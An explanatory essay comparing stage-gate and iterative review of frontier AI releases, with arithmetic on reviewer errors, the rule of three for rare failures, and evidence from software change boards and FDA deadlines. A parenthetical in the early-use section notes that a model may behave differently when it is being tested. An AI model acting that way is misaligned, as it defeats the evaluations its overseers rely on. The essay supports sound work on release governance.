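# Stage-Gate and Iterative Review of Frontier AI Model Releases

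## What a release decision is and the two ways to review it

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a model available, to whom, and on what conditions. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because a model that can break into well-defended software can do so for anyone with access. Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still do much of the testing behind these choices themselves.

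*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the rules for making a release decision a deployment decision protocol. Under the risk-management standards the paper reviews, this protocol is a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the deployment, or recalls a model already released. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that catch misuse, account limits and monitoring.

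A developer can review a release decision in two ways. Under stage-gate review, a model may not move to its next stage until named reviewers have approved it against stated criteria, so the burden of proof falls roughly on whoever wants to release it. Under iterative review, the developer releases the model in small steps, watches it in use, and corrects or withdraws it as evidence comes in. Much of that evidence comes from the release itself.

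Either kind of review can result in a missed hazard or a false hold. A missed hazard is a serious flaw that passes review and reaches users. A false hold is a delay or refusal of a model that would have been safe to release. Missed hazards tend to be discovered eventually because someone is hurt or complains, but most false holds are not, because no one can observe how a withheld model would have behaved in use. This makes it very hard to tell whether a cautious process is cautious enough or far too cautious.

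### The path from training to release

During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. Training may continue after testing starts, so the checkpoint that testers examine may not be the one that customers get. The developer's own staff and systems often start using the model before any release, for work such as coding and research. This is called internal deployment.

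Many developers next do a staged release, in which they give access to a few outside users or withhold some features, then widen access later. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI planned to share GPT-5.6 first with a small group of partners, on the Trump administration's recommendation (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public. Some developers go further and publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model processes information. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run the model without the developer.

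| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer decides | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A few researchers and testers | Whether to start or continue the run | Stop the run, shelve the checkpoint |
| Internal deployment | Its own staff and systems | Whether to put the model to work, and on what | Withdraw access |
| Limited access | Chosen partners, testers or customers | Who gets in, and with which features | Withdraw or narrow access |
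| General release | Any customer or member of the public | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Withdraw access, or return to an earlier version |
| Published weights | Anyone who has a copy | Whether to give up control of the model | Nothing, since copies stay in circulation |

Up to general release, the model normally runs on computers that the developer controls, and users only send it requests. The developer can therefore close an account, switch off a feature, or replace a released model or update with an earlier version (a rollback). These steps can prevent further harm, but they don't repair harm already done. Once the weights are published, the developer can't switch off copies that other people hold, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

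Hosted access is also reversible only while the developer keeps the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began a staged release, offering a hosted version first and planning to release the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Recent practice suggests that a release decision includes steps before general release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The same announcement changed the timing of two steps that come well before any customer is involved. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days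 before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

The early points matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties the company's work on stronger safeguards to all stages of training and to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The Axios story, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of the models and human control over them. Outsiders have little means of checking this. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies have become more open about external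 releases in recent years, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal ones, and some researchers suspect that companies largely lack rules for these decisions.

### Where stage-gate review comes from

The idea of stage-gate review is older than AI safety. In the 1960s, NASA used a scheme called phased project planning to manage contractors and suppliers on complicated space projects. According to *New-product Development Innovation and Commercialization Processes*, the scheme divided development into phases, each ending with a formal review.

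Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, turned this kind of review into a general method for companies. He told an interviewer in Five is' *Stage-Gate* (2013) that he had started by observing project teams in major firms developing new products. The term "Stage-Gate" first appeared in print in 1988, and Cooper's *Stage-gate systems* (1990) presented the method to managers as a new tool.

In the current version, which Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, sets out, a project begins with a search for ideas and then goes through five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and validation, and launch. A gate stands before each stage. The project team brings deliverables to the gate, such as test results and financial analyses, whose form everyone knows in advance. Senior managers, the gatekeepers, judge the project against criteria of two kinds, whether it is ready for the next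 stage and whether it is worth the money. They then choose one of four outcomes:

- Go: the project proceeds, with a budget, staff and a date for the next gate.
- Kill: the project ends.
- Hold: the project waits.
- Recycle: the team goes back and redoes work from the stage it has just finished.

Most of these parts have a counterpart in AI. The criteria are often capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards. The developer later publishes some of the deliverables in a system card, where it reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards when it releases the model. It may also issue a periodic risk report, in which it assesses the risk from all of its models together. Some of the evidence comes from external evaluators, who test the model or examine the developer's safety case.

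The gatekeepers' approval corresponds to sign-off, a recorded approval by a person or body whose refusal would stop or delay the release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and then, by OpenAI's account, recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. This recommendation is not sign-off, because it cannot by itself stop or delay a release. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a committee of the company's board has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, so its approval does meet the definition.

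Cooper's gates exist to protect the company's investment, a purpose that carries over badly to AI releases. He compares the gates to rounds of poker in which the bets get larger as the players see more cards. If the gatekeepers bet wrongly, the company loses its own money. But when an AI company wrongly releases a model, much of the loss may fall on people who had no part in the decision. Its gatekeepers then have weaker reasons to say no than Cooper's managers do, which is perhaps the main argument for letting somebody outside the company take part.

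Cooper was also an early critic of his own method. The abstract of his *Perspective third-generation new product processes* describes the gated systems of the day as a strong influence for the good, but also as too slow and too bureaucratic. A later update, *The Stage‐Gate® Idea‐to‐Launch Process*, lists the belief that the process is linear or rigid among the common misconceptions about it. Newer versions borrow frequent build-and-test cycles from software development. Describing stage-gate review as a rigid sequence of approvals is therefore something of a caricature, though people on both sides of the AI debate often argue as if that description were accurate.

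### Where iterative review comes from

Software developers commonly work in short cycles. They build a little, release it to users, and fix what breaks. This makes sense for an online service because engineers can often reverse a bad update quickly and most bugs do little harm.

The first well-known attempt at something similar with an AI model was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The larger versions generally produced more coherent text, and OpenAI worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. So it released the smallest version in February, the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the largest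 in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did with those nine months. OpenAI arranged for four outside research groups to study the model, through a legal agreement, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both. A group at Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They saw people discussing misuse but found no direct misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May.

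It's hard to say how much the delay achieved. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals. OpenAI also didn't control when a model like GPT-2 became available, since students at two universities replicated it during the delay and one group published a similar model. The lack of visible misuse fits two explanations. The slow release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, in which case the nine months were a false hold.

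Unlike most later staged releases, GPT-2's also moved from weaker to stronger models. OpenAI was publishing weights, so it could not take back any of the four steps, but it limited the risk by learning from a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. The staged releases of 2026 mostly keep the model the same and give more users access to it over time.

OpenAI later adopted iterative deployment as a policy. One of its early arguments was that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute more to the debate once they have used the technology. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a fuller argument. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant,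 which is how OpenAI says it handled GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also argued, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the new post moves OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He seems to be right about the history, because the 2019 paper explicitly describes using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is effectively iterative deployment. His worry about the burden of proof is more important, because a policy of learning from release doesn't specify how much anyone must know before the first release.

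### The case for each

The first argument for gates is that some harms are permanent. Before release, the developer holds every copy of the model and can still decide not to release it. Afterwards, nobody can retrieve a published weight file or undo an attack carried out with the model's help. If one such event would be bad enough, what people learn from it would not make up for the harm. The second argument is that a company with competitors and investors will find it easy to read ambiguous results as reassuring. This is a little harder when a named person must approve the release and is able to refuse.

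Supporters of iteration point to how much testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". If this is correct, delaying a release by a month to repeat the same tests will mostly produce the same results. But the first step here was very small, since OpenAI gave access only to its own staff and monitored their use. The episode is therefore much stronger evidence for monitored, limited use than for early general release.

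The two arguments are compatible because they concern different risks, and the large developers combine both kinds of review. When OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds, it described the new checks as a product of its experience with iterative deployment. According to Kumari, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic assess their models before and after release.

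The clearest recent case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it was the company's first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a gate: the company delayed parts of the model's development and release until it judged the safeguards sufficient. The release was also iterative, because OpenAI first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

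The same combination can include outside scrutiny. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access over unflattering findings.

A developer must therefore decide which risks to settle at a gate and which to leave to monitored use. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model before deployment, and it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, it considers monitoring after release a better tool than testing beforehand. This division is sensible for detection,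 since an influence campaign is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But OpenAI also admits that its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage, and a successfully manipulated election is hard to rerun. Neither kind of review works well for a risk that is both hard to test for in advance and hard to reverse afterwards.

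## Which risks more reviewers catch and which early use catches

Reviewers at a gate miss a hazard when they misjudge the evidence or when the evidence doesn't include the hazard. Monitored use misses a hazard that appears too rarely or too late for anyone to notice in time. Simple arithmetic can show roughly how large these gaps are and which of them a developer can close by adding reviewers or by waiting. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of any company's process, so how the results change with the inputs matters more than any single percentage.

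### What another reviewer adds

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how individual mistakes combine when several people judge the same project. Each project is either good or bad, and each person approves or rejects it with some chance of error. A hierarchy accepts a project only if every level approves it. A polyarchy, their word for decentralised decision-making, accepts a project if any member approves it. A committee accepts a project if at least a stated number of members approve it.

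Stage-gate review normally works like the hierarchy, in that all n reviewers must approve a release. Let m be the chance that one reviewer misses a real hazard, and f the chance that one reviewer wrongly objects to a safe model. If the reviewers err independently, they all approve a flawed model with probability mⁿ. The chance that at least one of them wrongly objects to a safe model and holds it back is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

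If m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, one reviewer passes 30% of flawed models and holds 10% of safe ones. Three reviewers pass 0.3³, or 2.7%, of flawed models, but they hold 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of safe ones. With each added reviewer, the reduction in missed hazards shrinks faster than the increase in false holds. The second reviewer cuts missed hazards by 21 percentage points and the third by only 6.3, while false holds rise by 9 points and then by 8.1.

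Requiring everyone's approval is only one possible rule, and the same two error rates give very different results under others:

| Who must approve | Flawed models that pass | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All of three | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| All of five | 0.2% | 41.0% |

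The four-of-five rule misses barely more hazards than three unanimous reviewers do, and it causes less than a third as many false holds. But this calculation assumes, as Sah and Stiglitz also do, that all reviewers judge every risk equally well. Release reviewers are usually specialists. If the only reviewer who understands biological weapons objects and the other four outvote her, the panel loses its only informed opinion on that risk. It therefore makes sense to tolerate one dissent among reviewers with similar expertise, but to give a veto to anyone who alone covers a hazard.

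Sah and Stiglitz find that a better set of projects calls for fewer levels of approval. The best number of reviewers depends on the ratio of the total loss from bad projects to the total gain from good ones if the organisation accepted everything. With the error rates above, and ignoring the cost of the reviewers' time, the best number of reviewers who must all approve is two when this ratio is 1, four when it is 10 and six when it is 100. A tenfold rise in the ratio therefore justifies only about two more reviewers. The best number for AI releases may be somewhat higher, because a rejected project in this account is lost permanently, whereas a developer can usually release a held model later.

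Reviewers can also do their jobs well and still have a record of mostly false holds. Suppose five of 100 models have a serious flaw. Three independent reviewers would stop nearly all of the five, but they would also hold about 26 of the 95 safe models. About five out of six holds would then be false, and the product team would have a long list of apparently pointless delays to complain about.

The risk rises if several developers build models with the same dangerous ability. Each company may run a strict hierarchy, but the ability reaches the public as soon as one of them approves a release. Sah and Stiglitz remark that an economy of many firms is, very roughly, a polyarchy of hierarchies. If three developers each have three independent reviewers, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets out is 7.9%, compared with 2.7% for a single developer. A developer can't lower this figure very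 far by adding reviewers of its own.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

All of these results assume that reviewers are independent, which seems to be the assumption least likely to hold. Reviewers of the same release tend to read the same test results, on the same checkpoint, written up by the same team. If the tests didn't cover a hazard, the third reviewer is no better able to catch it than the first.

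To allow for this, let b be the chance that the hazard leaves no trace in the evidence, and so no reviewer can see it. A flawed model then passes with probability b + (1 − b)mⁿ, where the second term is the chance that the evidence contains the hazard but every reviewer independently overlooks it.

With b = 0.2 and m = 0.3, three reviewers miss 22.2% of hazards, about eight times as many as they would if their errors were fully independent. Adding two more reviewers lowers the miss rate only to 20.2% and raises false holds from 27.1% to 41%. No number of reviewers can get the miss rate below 20%, because the remaining misses come from the evidence rather than from how reviewers judge it.

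Better tests reduce misses much more than the two extra reviewers did. If the developer adds a test that halves the blind spot, so that b falls to 0.1, the original three reviewers miss 12.4%. This adds no false holds as long as the new test doesn't raise many false alarms. A reviewer who brings new evidence, for example by attacking the model in a way the developer hasn't tried, helps more than one who rereads the file.

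Unanimous approval should also be less reassuring when reviewers share a blind spot, which the approvals themselves don't reveal. If a model initially has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, approval by three fully independent reviewers lowers that chance to about 0.2%, but approval by three who share the blind spot lowers it only to about 1.6%.

### Whether reviewers stay careful

So far m has been a fixed number, which assumes reviewers are equally careful whether they work alone or with ten others. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, pointed out that an organisation's structure influences both the errors people make within it and how those errors combine. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan applied a version of this point to the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued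 that adding security forces can increase the risk.

Don Norman's essay *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) sets out Sagan's three reasons. The first is the common-mode failure, in which a single event defeats all the backups. Norman's example is a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Similarly, reviewers with the same blind spots can all miss the same risk. The second is shirking, where people check less thoroughly because they know others are checking too. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they believe the system has become safer. For instance, a development team might send a half-finished safety analysis to the gate because it assumes the reviewers there will catch any mistakes.

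Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the reviews. He suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but a drawing that misled them all would explain this equally well. He adds that the most dedicated workers will find ways around any safety measure that stops them getting their work done. A gate that often holds back safe models gives people plenty of motive to get around it.

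Laboratory studies provide some evidence that people shirk when they share responsibility for checking. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants run a simulated chemical plant and check an automated control system's decisions. Some believed they were solely responsible for the checking, while others believed they shared it with a partner. Over 144 trials, people working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Counting decisions checked by either partner, pairs reached only 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and their misses had been independent, they would have covered about 137 decisions together.

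A later experiment was more encouraging. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither inspector slacked off. Pairs found 70.9% of the targets, against 39.8% for people working alone, and raised about twice as many false alarms (3.0 against 1.6 over 320 images). Both the detection rate and the number of false alarms are close to what the simple arithmetic gives for independent checkers.

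In a second version, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first, but Cymek had scripted them to suggest a very reliable colleague. Second inspectors now spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors 8.9. The marks stopped for the last quarter of the images, as if the colleague had become tired, and second inspectors found about three of the nine targets in those images. First inspectors found four, but the difference was not statistically significant, and second inspectors did no worse than people working alone. Overall, pairs still clearly did better than single inspectors.

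The two studies are small, and students looking for letters face none of the commercial pressure of a model launch. Still, the studies suggest that the damage from shirking depends on how the work is arranged. The easiest precaution is to have reviewers record their judgements before seeing anyone else's.

Extra reviewers could make a gate worse than a single reviewer if each addition makes everyone less reliable. Cymek and colleagues report an example of Sagan's in which each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three then do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. For reviewers who would each catch 70% of hazards alone, the result depends heavily on what the 15% means. If each addition lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers together catch about 80%, three catch 78% and four catch 68%, which is worse than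 one. If each addition instead lowers everyone's rate by 15% of its current value, the combined rate rises to about 90% with five reviewers and falls below 70% only in very large groups.

In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments show that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same seems true of reviewers. A second or third careful reviewer probably helps, but the case for a seventh, who reads the same report and knows that six colleagues have approved it, is very weak.

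### What early use can show

Customers type things that no evaluator would, so they can expose a hazard that every reviewer misses. What they expose is limited mainly by how many customers there are.

If a model fails in a fraction q of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent conversations is (1 − q)ⁿ. For small q this is close to e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. So after n independent conversations without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. The paper gave the rule for samples of more than 30.

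If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still produce 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

It is also useful to turn the question round and ask how likely a trial of 10,000 conversations is to reveal a flaw of a given frequency:

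| Conversations in which the flaw appears | Chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 | Failures per day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 |

A small trial is therefore good at finding common flaws but nearly useless for finding rare ones, which can still affect many people at this scale. A larger trial lowers the bound in proportion to its size. If the developer gives the model 1% of its traffic for a week and sees no failures in 7 million conversations, the bound falls from 30,000 failures a day to about 43.

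The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises a failure when it happens. If monitoring picks up only one failure in ten, 10,000 apparently clean conversations are worth only 1,000, and the bound goes up to 300,000 a day. Early users must resemble later ones as well. Trusted partners who signed an agreement will not behave like criminals looking for a way in, so a clean month with the partners says rather little about the criminals. (The same difficulty affects tests at a gate, and it gets worse if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.)

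The bound can also be misused by treating it as a forecast. Thirty thousand failures a day is the highest figure reasonably consistent with the evidence, and the true figure may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds in later decisions in order to be conservative may backfire, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The paper instead proposes stating beforehand what one already believes about the failure rate, then updating that belief on the clean record. Assuming complete ignorance doesn't avoid the problem, because two standard ways of representing it give average estimates of about 10,000 and 5,000 failures a day after the same 10,000 clean conversations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these bounds compounds the pessimism, so a developer that adds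 up the bounds for ten separate harms will overstate the total.

Counting failures also misses cases where the model gave a safe response but came close to giving a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can measure the trend on a small sample and extend it to a larger one. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries.

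This partly closes the gap between a test and a launch, but a thousand times 10,000 is 10 million, a tenth of one day's use in the example. The method also works only if someone has named the behaviour in advance and the queries resemble those users will send. It is good for estimating how often a known hazard will occur, but helps much less with one nobody has imagined.

### When a hold is worth its cost

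A developer rarely has to choose between reviewing a model and not reviewing it. The practical choice is whether to hold it for another t days at a gate or to release it in small steps now. A rough rule is to hold if

p · d · L > c · t

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and d is the extra chance that the gate catches the flaw, compared with releasing now. L is the loss the flaw would cause before iterative review contained it, and c is the loss from one day's delay. The left side is the expected loss that the hold prevents, and the right side is the loss that the hold causes.

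Let p be 0.05, d be 0.4 and t be 20 days. The left side is then 0.02 × L and the right side is 20 × c, so the hold is worthwhile only if L is more than 1,000 times c. If a day's delay costs $1 million, the flaw would have to cause more than $1 billion of harm before the developer contained it. These inputs are as illustrative as the earlier ones, and modest changes to them move the threshold a lot. With p at 0.1 and d at 0.6 it is about 330 times c, and with p at 0.01 and d at 0.1 it is 20,000 times c. The formula is more useful for finding which guess people disagree about than for settling an argument about a real model, which nobody should do with guesses.

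Often it is about d, which is close to zero if reviewers only repeat old tests during the pause. If the 20 days are used for two more reviewers of the same evidence, d is about 0.02 based on the earlier figures, and L must exceed roughly 20,000 times c. If they are used for the new test that halves the blind spot, d is about 0.1, and L must exceed roughly 4,100 times c. People who call for a delay should be able to say what the developer will learn during it.

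The rule as written counts only the planned delay, but reviewers sometimes object to safe models, and resolving an objection takes time. If three reviewers wrongly hold 27.1% of safe models and each wrongful hold adds 30 days, the average delay grows by almost eight days, and the threshold in the example rises from 1,000 to nearly 1,400 times c.

Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing in sequence lengthens delays, which reduce a project's value because the gains arrive later and competitors may act first. Reviewing in sequence does save effort, since nobody needs to examine a project that an earlier reviewer has rejected. With the error rates above, a flawed model would take up 1.4 reviews on average instead of three. For a frontier release, the delay probably matters more than the reviewers' time, so it makes sense for them to work at the same time. This also prevents them from relying on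 one another's approvals.

The threshold also depends on whose losses count, since outsiders may bear much of L while the developer bears almost all of c. A self-interested company that bears a tenth of L will hold the model only if L is at least 10,000 times c, even though 1,000 times would be enough for society. The public can bear some of c too. For example, delaying a model that finds software vulnerabilities also delays the people who would use it to fix them.

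### Frequent, rare, delayed and irreversible harms

For a harm that users can recognise and the developer can stop, L is roughly the harm done per day multiplied by the number of days the developer takes to contain it. If a flaw appears in one conversation in a thousand, a small trial will almost certainly reveal it within hours. Even if the flaw did ten times as much damage per day at full scale as a day's delay does, containing it in three days would keep L at 30 times c, far below the threshold of 1,000. A long hold to look for frequent and reversible harms, such as bad advice on formatting a spreadsheet or refusals of harmless questions, therefore wastes time, and these harms belong mostly to iterative review.

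Rare harms are more complicated because a harm can be rare for two reasons. Very few customers ask for help with a biological weapon, so early use gives almost no evidence about whether the model would provide it. But an expert tester can ask for it a thousand times in an afternoon. When a harm is rare in ordinary use but easy to provoke deliberately, a gate has a large d and works much better than early use. Other harms are rare because they depend on an unusual combination of circumstances that no one has foreseen. Testers can't deliberately provoke these, so d is small, and the developer's best hope is to widen access slowly enough that the first cases appear while there are still few users.

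When a harm is delayed, the number of clean conversations is misleading. Suppose that a model writes subtly insecure code and that attackers take five months to discover the weakness. After two weeks of use, the developer may have millions of conversations with no known failure, but all of them are too recent for the harm to have appeared. At ten times c per day, 150 days of undetected harm gives an L of 1,500 times c, which would justify the 20-day hold in the example if d were 0.4. But a 20-day gate is also too short to observe a five-month effect. If its reviewers have only a 5% extra chance of catching the flaw, L would have to reach 8,000 times c to justify the hold. It makes more sense to test at the gate for an early sign of the harm, such as the insecure code itself. Where there is no such sign, the developer can keep a small group of users on the model for a long time before widening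 access, though it will learn slowly.

When a harm is irreversible, containing it quickly doesn't keep the loss small. A rollback an hour after a deadly attack leaves most of L in place. Early use can reveal a flaw that causes such harm only by letting the harm happen, so the developer needs to look for the flaw beforehand, even if the search is imperfect. The same is true of any serious flaw in a model whose weights the developer publishes.

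The inequality gives little guidance for the worst outcomes, however. If L is large enough, even a tiny p and d will always justify another 20 days, so the developer will never release anything. Some people would accept that for a sufficiently dangerous model. Anyone who doesn't has to decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable and what evidence would show that a model is below that level.

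## What other industries found when they measured approval processes

The calculations above use invented error rates. AI developers have released too few frontier models for anyone to estimate the real rates with much confidence, so this section looks at industries with longer records. Software companies approve thousands of changes, and drug regulators collect reports of harm from the medicines they have approved. Spaceflight and aviation offer fewer cases, but investigators have reconstructed some of their worst approvals in great detail.

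### Change boards in software

At many companies, a change advisory board made up of people outside the team must approve new code before it goes into a live service. DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, surveys software workers about practices like this. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported the early results in *Accelerate* (2018). Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval was not correlated with the change failure rate, which is the share of changes that break something and need fixing. *Accelerate* concludes that approval by an external body is worse than no approval process.

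Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* attributes that result to DORA's surveys of 2014 to 2017. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that the 2019 survey again linked formal outside review to worse delivery performance, and again found no evidence linking it to fewer failures. In the 2019 report, respondents whose companies required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Part of this is almost true by definition, because DORA counts slow delivery as poor performance and waiting for a board is slow, so the lack of evidence for fewer failures is the more interesting result.

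DORA's explanation is that when approval takes a long time, teams save up their changes and release many at once. A large release has more parts that can break, and engineers have more possible causes to check when something does. Companies often react to the failures by adding more approvals, which makes releases larger still. DORA reports that its 2019 data supported the idea that heavy approval leads to larger releases, and those to more failures. *Accelerate* had found no correlation between approval and failures, so the evidence that approval boards cause failures is less consistent than the evidence that they cause delay.

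All of this relies on survey respondents, who estimated their own teams' failure rates and could not report failures they never noticed. A bigger problem is that companies don't choose their approval processes at random. Octopus Deploy, which is very critical of the boards, mentions that companies sometimes introduce them after a series of failed deployments. Suppose a board lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%, and only companies with a 20% rate set one up, while the rest were at 15% all along. Both groups would then report the same failure rate, even though the boards had prevented a quarter of the failures at the companies that used them. Researchers cannot easily distinguish this case from one where boards have no effect if they survey companies only once.

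Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review from outside DORA, in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards at financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they examined, and that some had not rejected a single change during 2019. The regulator saw this as a reason to doubt the boards' effectiveness. A high approval rate doesn't prove that boards are ineffective, since a perfect board would also approve nearly everything if nearly every change were safe. But it is hard to reconcile with independent and fairly strict reviewers. Three such reviewers who must all agree would approve only about 69% of changes, assuming the error rates used earlier and that 5% of changes are flawed.

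For AI, the software results carry over best to small updates that the developer can make often and reverse quickly, such as a revised instruction to the model or a minor fix to a classifier. A new frontier model is one large change that nobody can split into parts, and a failure rate based on outages would miss a model that gives competent help to a criminal. DORA would still keep the boards, but it would move the detailed checking to colleagues and automated tests, flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and leave the board to decide how much business risk to accept for an earlier launch. The decision to release a frontier model is mostly about that tradeoff.

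### Drug approvals close to a deadline

An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the agency's review is a gate with a real veto. Reviews were slow until the 1990s. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. According to Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, the FDA's targets were to complete its review of 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within 12 months, later cut to 10. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products, found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months after a further law of 2012.

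The FDA's review deadlines let researchers compare decisions made under time pressure with the agency's other decisions. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market and new boxed warnings, the agency's most prominent alert to doctors.

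The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted some corrections but said the agency's records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He then repeated the analysis with corrected and more recent data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005: 15% of the 88 deadline drugs later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed entries could noticeably change them.

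A more basic objection is that reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and need all the available time for the difficult ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would then cause more harm even if no reviewer had rushed.

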